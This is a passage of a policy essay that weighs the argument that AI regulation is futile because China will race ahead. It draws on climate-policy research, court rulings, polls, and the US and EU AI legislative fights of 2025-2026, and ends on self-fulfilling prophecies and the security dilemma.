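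*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) classifies twelve arguments made by people who accept that the climate is changing but justify doing little about it. Three of its categories overlap with the China argument.

In climate policy, "whataboutism" is the claim that others emit more and so have a greater responsibility to act. The British politician Nigel Farage, for example, objected to closing smelters and steelworks in a country that produced 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. The "free rider" excuse is the claim that others will take advantage of a country that goes first. Josh Manuatu, an Australian political activist, said that if Australia stopped emitting altogether, other countries "would simply increase their emissions". People who "surrender" say that nobody can make the necessary changes, or that it is already too late.

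Trump's claim that China has no guardrails on AI is close to whataboutism. Premises 2 and 3 resemble the free-rider excuse, and inevitabilism is a kind of surrender.

Lamb and his colleagues drew up their list from their own knowledge and refined it with news articles and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They say they cannot tell how often people use these arguments or how much effect the arguments have. They also accept that the arguments contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, replied that context matters in judging the arguments. For instance, a minister from Bangladesh who points to larger emitters has a better case than one from a rich country.

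Economists can test both Manuatu's claim and Ford's. They call the rise in emissions abroad that results from a cut at home carbon leakage. Factories may move to countries without limits, and lower demand for fuel in one place makes it cheaper elsewhere. Ford's claim requires leakage of more than 100 per cent. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 studies, most of them based on economic models, and found average leakage of about 14 per cent. At that rate, if a group of countries cut emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by 14 tonnes and global emissions would still fall by 86 tonnes.

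### Would voters act alone?

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined surveys from 26 countries and found that most people did not make climate action conditional on other countries acting too. Politicians often assume the opposite about voters when they insist that China must also act. In 2009 pollsters asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible, and the figure for Americans was 76 per cent.

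A World Bank poll in 16 countries asked people what their country should do if the others reached an agreement in Copenhagen, and what it should do if they did not. On average, 86 per cent wanted action with or without an agreement, and 8 per cent wanted it only if there was one. The second question asked whether their country would have a "responsibility" to act, which may have encouraged people to say yes, but the other poll did not use that wording and gave a similar result.

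Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans how their country should respond to five situations, from a large rise in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large fall. They scored each answer from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use at current levels, 64 if they cut it a little and over 70 if they cut it a lot. If they increased it, the average was still about 53. Cuts by other countries therefore encouraged some Americans to do more, but increases did not, on average, make them want to do less. The sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though the pattern was similar in both parties.

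*Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* (Takemura 2015) describes a survey in which Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer tested the futility argument more directly, with about 1,200 people in each of the United States and India. Bernauer and Gampfer told some Americans that many experts think the United States cannot solve the problem alone, since it produces only a fifth of carbon emissions. Support for acting alone fell by about a sixth, from 72 to 60 per cent, but was still the majority view. A similar message in India lowered support from 60 to 58 per cent. *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2017), a later review of such research, likewise found that support drops somewhat when researchers mention costs and free-riding, but remains high.

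A larger experiment was less encouraging for people who want their country to go first. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Approval was 53 per cent when only their own country would adopt the tax and 59 per cent when other major economies would too, a difference that can decide a vote when the public is so evenly split.

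The cost to households mattered more, though. In another experiment, which also included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of climate policies. Raising the monthly cost from the lowest level to the highest ($53 to $213 in the United States) reduced support by 17 points. Support rose by only about 5 points if other countries put at least 60 per cent of their climate spending into cutting emissions.

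The Chinese public does not seem to demand that others go first either. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer showed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States various facts about other countries' coal use. The facts had almost no effect on the Chinese respondents' preferences. The results may understate reciprocity, because burning less coal also cleans the local air, and most of the Chinese respondents misunderstood the figures for their own country. In their further experiments in the two countries, reported in *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), news of other countries' cuts increased support for action at home. The effect of news of increases depended on which country was polluting and on what the respondents' own country had done.

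Going first without conditions may also help. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad only if the pledge was unconditional. People who favour conditional restraint on AI might therefore do well to begin with a small step that does not depend on China. But that is an inference from how the public responds, and public opinion may have less influence on China's leaders because they do not have to win elections.

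### Who pays at home

If most voters would accept cuts regardless of what China does, something else must explain why governments have done so little. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) think in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the main cause is conflict within each country over who pays. Climate policy hurts coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry, and helps people who make clean technology or suffer from a warmer climate. Policy depends on which side is stronger. They concluded from statistics, archives and interviews that governments adopt climate policies whether or not other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free-riding.

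Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Sweden did so in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. But Sweden soon gave its manufacturers a much lower rate, because they competed with foreign companies that paid no such tax. Fear of foreign competition therefore affected how Sweden designed its tax, even though it did not prevent the tax.

Aklin and Mildenberger admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because they often predict the same behaviour. Ford told the Senate that the treaty would exempt China and put Kentucky's miners out of work. Either concern alone would explain his vote. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disputed the paper's description of the theory of free-riding. In a simple version of that theory, whatever the others do, each country cuts emissions until a further cut would cost it more than it gains. It still cuts too little, because it ignores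 the benefit to everybody else. So a government that acts without waiting for others may still be free-riding.

Steelworkers who compete with Chinese mills are better placed to stop a climate policy than voters who mildly support it. This matters for AI too, because companies that would have to pay for safety tests have more reason than the people those tests would protect to mention China.

### How Germany made solar power cheap for China

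The senators of 1997 were right about Chinese emissions. Hagel expected China to overtake the United States by 2015, and it did in about 2006. The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol did nothing to slow China's emissions, which nearly tripled between 2000 and 2012.

Germany took the opposite approach. In 2000 it guaranteed people who installed solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the going price, for 20 years. Other customers paid for this through their bills. Germany is not very sunny, so this was an extremely expensive way to reduce its own carbon dioxide emissions, which are only about 2 per cent of the world's total.

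But the guarantee created a large market for panels, and Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply it, often with European machinery and cheap loans from Chinese banks. As they produced more panels, they found cheaper ways to make them. A panel cost several dollars per watt of capacity in 2000 and roughly ten cents by 2025. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market, in Germany and elsewhere, accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2012.

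China then started using the panels itself. In 2024 it installed 277 gigawatts of solar power, more than twice as much as Germany had installed in its entire history. German policy had helped make it in China's interest to install solar power, without any agreement between the two countries.

This hurt Germany's own manufacturers. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 because it could not match Chinese prices. The policy would count as a failure if the main goal was for Germany to lead the solar industry, but people who mainly wanted cheap solar power would call it one of the most successful climate policies ever.

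China's political position changed as well. In November 2014 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama announced targets together, and China promised for the first time that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak, around 2030. Almost every country made a pledge under the Paris Agreement the following year. In September 2025 Xi promised to cut China's greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

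At the start of 2026 China was emitting about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost a third of the world's total and roughly two and a half times as much as the United States. Its emissions had hardly changed for nearly two years. Lauri Myllyvirta, of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, estimated that they fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025, while the Global Carbon Project had projected a rise of 0.4 per cent. China is still building coal power stations, so it is too early to be sure that its emissions have peaked, but "China will emit anyway" is now a much worse guide to how fast they will grow.

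### A hundred bandits and a bowl of beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the reasoning behind such arguments in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. Later the bandits feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

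Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, we should divide it among the acts that cause it. If it takes 100 stolen beans to leave someone hungry, each theft does a hundredth of that harm. The same reasoning is also a reply to Farage's remark about 1.8 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.0005°C. Nobody could feel that warming, but it affects billions of people for centuries.

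A bandit might also say that another bandit would take his place if he stayed at home. Dividing up the harm does not answer this excuse, because the villagers would lose every bean whether he went or not. Glover took this excuse more seriously. He discussed a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise do it, and thought such a defence could sometimes succeed if only results matter. But he also thought we should count how a refusal affects other people, who may follow the example.

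The excuse that others will act anyway holds only to the extent that they would replace what a country gives up. With leakage of 14 per cent, emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes a country cuts, so most of the cut remains. In AI, a Chinese replacement would probably arrive months later, but people who make the China argument often assume it would be complete and immediate.

### What the judges said

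In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states and cities sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that American limits would not protect those states and cities, partly because emissions from China and India would probably grow by more than the limits cut. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere", and noted that American transport produced 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because he saw no proof that limits on new American cars would save any of Massachusetts's coastline.

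The agency had also argued that limiting emissions at home would weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries. The court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not allow the agency to rely on this reason. In February 2026 the agency nevertheless repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, arguing in part that even ending all emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate.

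The Dutch government made a similar argument against Urgenda, an environmental group that sued it for deeper cuts. The Netherlands produces less than half a per cent of the world's emissions. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that every country is responsible for its own share, and that the government had to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government narrowly met that target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

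An Australian case earlier that year dealt with the bandit's other excuse. The mining company Gloucester Resources argued that if it could not dig a coal mine in New South Wales, steelmakers would buy their coal elsewhere. Lawyers call this market substitution. Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that another mine would take its place, and added that a project's harm does not become acceptable because somebody else might cause it. He also had strong local reasons to refuse permission, including the mine's effect on the landscape and the nearby town. Other Australian courts had accepted market substitution, for example in a case over the much larger Carmichael mine in Queensland.

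The International Court of Justice held in an advisory opinion of July 2025 that all states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can be responsible for breaking this duty even when many others contributed to the damage. The opinion is not binding, and states differ in how much they must do, but a government can no longer easily claim that international law excuses it because China emits more.

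These courts applied pollution and human rights laws, and none had to decide whether a rival would gain military power. Their rulings are therefore most useful to supporters of AI rules that incrementally reduce harms such as fraud or discrimination. The rulings would be of little help to a judge who has to weigh a lead over China.

### Three problems compared

How much we can learn about AI from climate policy depends on which danger from AI we mean. The table compares climate change with the two AI dangers that have most divided people over the China argument.

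| | Climate change | A rival's military advantage from AI | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the harm builds up** | Mostly tonne by tonne, with some tipping points | With the size of the gap, perhaps up to a point where the leader can dominate | One disaster may be enough, but each careless project adds to the chance of it |
| **Does the country that holds back lose relative power?** | A little, through lost industry | Yes, and that loss is the harm | Yes, if it slows research, but the disaster would hurt both sides |
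| **How many must take part?** | Nearly 200 countries, though China, the United States, India and the EU emit about 60 per cent of carbon dioxide | Two governments and a few companies | The same few at present, more as computing gets cheaper |
| **Can others check compliance?** | Fairly well for fossil fuels, less well for methane and forests | Chips and large data centres, yes; software, hardly | As for military AI, though there is less to gain by cheating |
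| **Does early action make it cheaper for others to follow?** | Yes, through cheaper solar panels and batteries | No | Perhaps, if the first country shares its safety methods |

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classified problems by whose effort determines the outcome. The climate depends on the total effort of all countries, so any country's emissions cut does some good. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because the disease could spread again from a single place. If one uncontrolled AI system could endanger everybody, controlling AI is more like eradicating smallpox than limiting climate change. American caution would then do little good if a Chinese laboratory was careless.

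But the chance of a disaster matters as well as its size. Suppose an American and a Chinese project each have a 5 per cent chance of causing one, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75 per cent if both go ahead and 5 per cent if only the Chinese project does, so American restraint alone removes nearly half the risk. If each project instead had a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster, American restraint would reduce the risk only from 99 to 90 per cent. Restraint by one country therefore removes a much larger share of the risk when each project is fairly safe than when each is almost certain to cause a disaster.

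That does not prove that a country should hold back alone, because it may also lose power to its rival. In the earlier game with a shared danger, holding back alone was the better choice only if joining the race raised the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to more than about 21 per cent. Two independent 10 per cent risks combine to 19 per cent, just below that threshold, so with those payoffs the danger almost outweighs the strategic reason to race.

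The comparison with climate policy is much weaker for military AI. If Germany closes a coal power station, China gets a slightly cooler climate along with everyone else, but it gains nothing it could use against Germany. If the United States gives up a military use of AI and China does not, China may gain the very advantage the United States feared. Examples from climate policy don't reassure someone with that fear.

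The problem of losing control of AI has some of the features that made Germany's policy work. If a country finds a cheap way of keeping AI under control, it can publish it, and its rivals will have their own reasons to use it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, developed partly as safety research. Chinese and American companies now use versions of it because it makes chatbots follow instructions better. But the method also helped to make chatbots a commercial success, which increased the pressure to race.

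### What each side can take from the comparison

Hawks can point out that climate change was in many ways the easier problem. Countries could measure most of each other's emissions, and no country risked conquest by cutting its own. Even so, it took 23 years from the first climate treaty, in 1992, to reach an agreement in which almost every country made a pledge. Governments face no penalty for missing their targets, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, negotiations at that pace would be far too slow.

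Q-Cells is also a useful example for hawks. A country can benefit the world and lose an industry to China in the process. Most people would accept that for solar panels, but might not for a technology with large military uses.

People who favour restraint can reply that two countries and a few companies should be able to move faster than nearly 200 countries. They can also point out that in 1997 Byrd complained of China's "steadfast refusal" to accept any binding obligation, and that 17 years later China set a date for its emissions to peak, mostly for its own reasons, including air pollution in its cities and an industry that wanted to sell solar panels. China could likewise come to limit AI because it feared losing control, whether or not it trusted the United States.

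Climate policy also offers a way to deal with a rival that will not join. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so foreign producers gain less from weaker rules in their own countries. Tingley and Tomz found that many people were willing to impose economic sanctions on polluters. The United States could similarly require all companies that sell AI models to Americans, including Chinese companies, to pass the same safety tests. That would protect American companies at home but not abroad, and it would not stop anyone from downloading an open model.

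Under the Senate's second condition, senators could have rejected the treaty for its cost even if China had accepted limits in 1997, and Hagel would probably have done so. When Trump first announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement, in 2017, China had already made a pledge, though a weak one that let its emissions keep growing. It is therefore useful to ask an opponent of an AI safety rule whether he would support it if China adopted it too. If he would, he has a reason to want talks with Beijing; otherwise his real objection is to the rule itself, and he should be prepared to defend that objection without mentioning China.

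## Has the argument stopped AI regulation?

The China argument has probably done more to weaken AI rules than to prevent them. In December 2026 there was still no federal law requiring American companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety. The argument's supporters also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress has not done so, and several states have passed laws on the most powerful models.

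### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, later tied this moratorium to federal money, so that states would have to hold off on regulating AI to get certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

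The measure "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Doug Kelly, who runs a group aligned with technology companies, said "We're in a race with China", the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "50 different states hyper-regulating AI" would be a risk to national security, according to the news site The Daily BS (2025). These are all jeopardy arguments, and nobody was claiming that state laws would fail to protect people.

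Many of Trump's allies opposed the moratorium. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, also wrote to Congress against it.

Some opponents of the moratorium accepted that competition with China mattered. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote that he recognised "the risks of both overregulation at home and competition from China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025). He still opposed the moratorium because it threatened Tennessee laws such as the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership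 in AI while still protecting consumers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Cruz tried to save the moratorium by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn then backed out, saying the new wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority and blamed people and groups that he said "hated the moratorium", including China.

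The count makes the defeat look more decisive than it was. Hours before the vote, the moratorium seemed likely to survive, according to the head of the children's group Common Sense Media. The Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the moratorium's failure to how its sponsors had to draft it to fit the rules for budget bills, not to near-unanimous support for state AI laws. The vote is therefore good evidence that the China argument could not overcome opposition from governors, parents and musicians in this case, but not that 99 senators disbelieved the argument.

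Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). The following year, the best Chinese models were still several months behind the best American ones, but the main state laws had barely had time to slow anyone down.

### From an executive order to the FRONTIER Act

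In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws. That attempt failed too, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

On 11 December Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some broadband money. In March 2026 the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws.

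The table shows how supporters invoked competition at each step. The quotations come from the documents already mentioned and from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), Crowdfund Insider's *President Trump Introduces National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework Aiming for Federal Oversight* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

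| Step | How supporters invoked competition | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Moratorium (May to July 2025)** | "beat China in the AI race" (Cruz's committee) | The Senate removed it |
| **Executive Order 14365 (December 2025)** | "race with adversaries for supremacy" (the order); "China will easily catch us" (Trump) | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| **White House framework (March 2026)** | "win the AI race" (White House); "beat China in the global AI race" (House Republican leaders) | Congress has not enacted it |
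| **FRONTIER Act (draft June, bill July 2026)** | "continues to lead the world in AI" (Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor) | Still before the House, and its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

Politicians mentioned China when discussing the executive order and the March framework, but China does not appear in the text of the order or in the White House's announcement of the framework. The order's specific complaints are that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. None of these complaints depends on China's actions. The order also told officials not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, which had been one of the main disputes in the Senate.

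The complaint about fifty sets of rules is also a weak argument for lax rules. A strict federal law would remove the patchwork just as well as a permissive one, and a push for uniform rules can easily become a push for stronger ones, as the history of the FRONTIER Act shows.

The act began as a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, including parts of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the bill would turn a floor under state rules into "a federal ceiling".

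Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the narrower bill that followed on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain.

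On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced that her new version would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also require disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. After a year and a half of warnings that state laws would help China, the leading House bill would leave the strictest of those laws in place.

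The administration has kept trying to override state laws without Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC objects that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

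### What the states passed and what they dropped

Many state legislators were not persuaded that regulation was pointless. More than 20 states, some led by Democrats and some by Republicans, had passed AI laws by July 2025, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December, about a week after Trump's order. Illinois passed SB 315, its own law on the most powerful models. In May 2026 the technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

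Some of these laws were much weaker than the versions legislators had first supported, though.

| | Earlier version | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | SB 1047 (2024): compulsory safety testing, yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down | SB 53 (2025): published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| **New York** | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it: no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million | RAISE Act as amended: published safety plans, incident reports and fines of up to $3 million |
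| **Colorado** | AI Act of 2024: duties to assess systems and prevent discrimination | Law of May 2026: mainly duties to notify people |

The China argument was one of several pressures behind these changes. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would help China, but Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed it because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law. Companies that disliked a patchwork of state laws wanted this, and a company can have that objection whether or not it has Chinese competitors.

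The argument was more directly linked to the replacement of Colorado's 2024 AI act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act, and legislators replaced it before any court ruled. The department was acting in line with an order that Trump had justified as a way to win the AI race. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the act on the day he signed it, so Colorado might well have weakened it without the lawsuits.

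The argument has most clearly affected the federal executive, where the president can act on it alone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report their safety tests, and told officials to remove barriers to American leadership. In June 2026, he responded to the risks of powerful models by setting up voluntary reviews for companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes even these reviews as part of an effort to make the United States "the global leader in AI".

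The White House accord of 29 September took the same approach. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce those promises. A company can therefore stop complying when it thinks a rival is catching up, which is when the safeguards matter most.

European legislators also weakened their rules by delaying them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Concern about competitiveness was part of the reason. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology and that its digital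 rules burdened its companies.

The EU also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It kept in force the duties that had applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It would probably have postponed those duties if its main motive had been fear of losing a race to superintelligence.

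### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans do not seem to think that regulating AI is futile. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far.

A 2025 poll question comes closer to the China argument because it included a trade-off between rules and speed. Gallup and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project asked about 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But the question did not mention China, and some people who chose the rules might change their minds if they thought China would take the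 lead.

The technology trade group TechNet did ask about China in a June 2025 Morning Consult poll. Axios reported that most respondents supported a national AI standard and thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. That is some evidence that the argument persuades people, although TechNet had an interest in the answer. But someone could agree with both statements and still want Congress to pass a very demanding law, because the statements are about who should make the rules, not how strict the rules should be.

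In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave 2,000 American adults one of several short texts about AI competition between the United States and China. Assigning the texts at random separated their effect from what people already believed. A nationalist text made little difference to people's views, but a text that warned of war lowered support for spending more on military AI.

That suggests that race framing does not easily change minds, but Zhang and Dafoe measured support for military spending and for cooperation with China, not for regulation. They also ran the experiment more than four years before ChatGPT. In a direct test, researchers would tell some people that China will go ahead regardless, then ask everyone about a safety rule. Bernauer and Gampfer's climate survey used a similar message. The researchers would also need to explain what the rule does, since people might accept an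 audit and reject a pause.

### The elections of November 2026

Opposition to data centres was one of the surprises of the midterm elections. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new one in their community. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count in which voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, but notes that other counts differ.

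These votes count against the idea that Americans have accepted AI as inevitable. A ban on data centres could slow AI more than a rule about publishing safety plans, because companies need the computing power. A single town's ban can't slow it much, since a developer can build in the next town, and some analysts expected projects to move to other states. Voters supported the restrictions anyway, perhaps because they mainly cared about what happened in their own town.

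Most of these voters were probably not voting on the safety of advanced AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed having a data centre built in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity or water. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. But voters who thought that AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

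It is also hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the survey researchers controlled for party and ideology, but they may have had other reasons. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and stressed the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised to stop issuing permits for data centres and still lost. The results are good evidence that a politician can support limits on the AI industry and win, but they give little reason to think that voters heard the China argument and rejected it.

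### Other reasons for weak federal law

Congress might have failed to regulate AI even if nobody had mentioned China. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required social media companies to protect children from certain harms, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders objected mainly on free speech grounds, and the House never voted on it. Congress can act on narrow problems, as it did in 2025 with a law against sexual deepfakes, but it has failed for decades to agree on a general privacy law.

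Lobbying is another explanation. The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and they lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in 2026. Money seems to have worked badly in public fights. It may work better in private negotiations over a bill's wording, like those that weakened the RAISE Act, but its influence there is very hard to separate from that of lobbyists' arguments.

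Disputes over federalism explain why preemption failed but not why there is no federal safety law. Republican governors wanted to keep their own power to regulate, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, objected to "destroying federalism". Neither objection prevents Congress from adding federal rules on top of state ones. But the two issues became linked, because companies and many Republicans wanted preemption in exchange for federal rules, and many Democrats rejected that trade.

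Partisanship will matter more from 2027, when Democrats will control Congress but Trump will still be able to veto their bills. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass an AI law. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The China argument could therefore block a strong federal law by persuading Trump and enough Republicans in one chamber, even if it didn't persuade most voters or legislators.

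## Does belief in the race bring the race about?

The China argument may help to create the rivalry it describes, because American officials act on it and Chinese officials can see what they do. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) claimed that this was already happening. She argued that the more the West treats AI as a winner-takes-all contest, the more China feels compelled to speed up, and that Chinese progress then seems to justify the West's fears. If she is right, premise 1 could be false when Americans first assert it but become true as they act on it.

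### A run on the bank

Merton (1948) named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as a false belief that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the belief come true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the bank does fail when the customers rush to withdraw their money, and they conclude that the rumour was true. In another of his examples, the officials of two countries think war is "inevitable". Each side answers the other's moves with "defensive" ones of its own, weapons pile up, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

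It is hard to prove that a belief about a rival was false at the start, because the rival may not have decided what to do. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore defines the term to include arbitrary beliefs, where a different belief would have produced a different result. He adds that at least some of the people involved must get the order of events wrong and think their belief followed from the facts it created. British drivers keep left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this is the reason, so it isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in his sense.

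Biggs also cites economic historians who found that bank runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time but seldom destroyed one. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors before the panic began. So we shouldn't assume that a prophecy fulfilled itself just because the story is plausible.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why governments are prone to this trap even when none of them wants to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British ministers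 feared an invasion.

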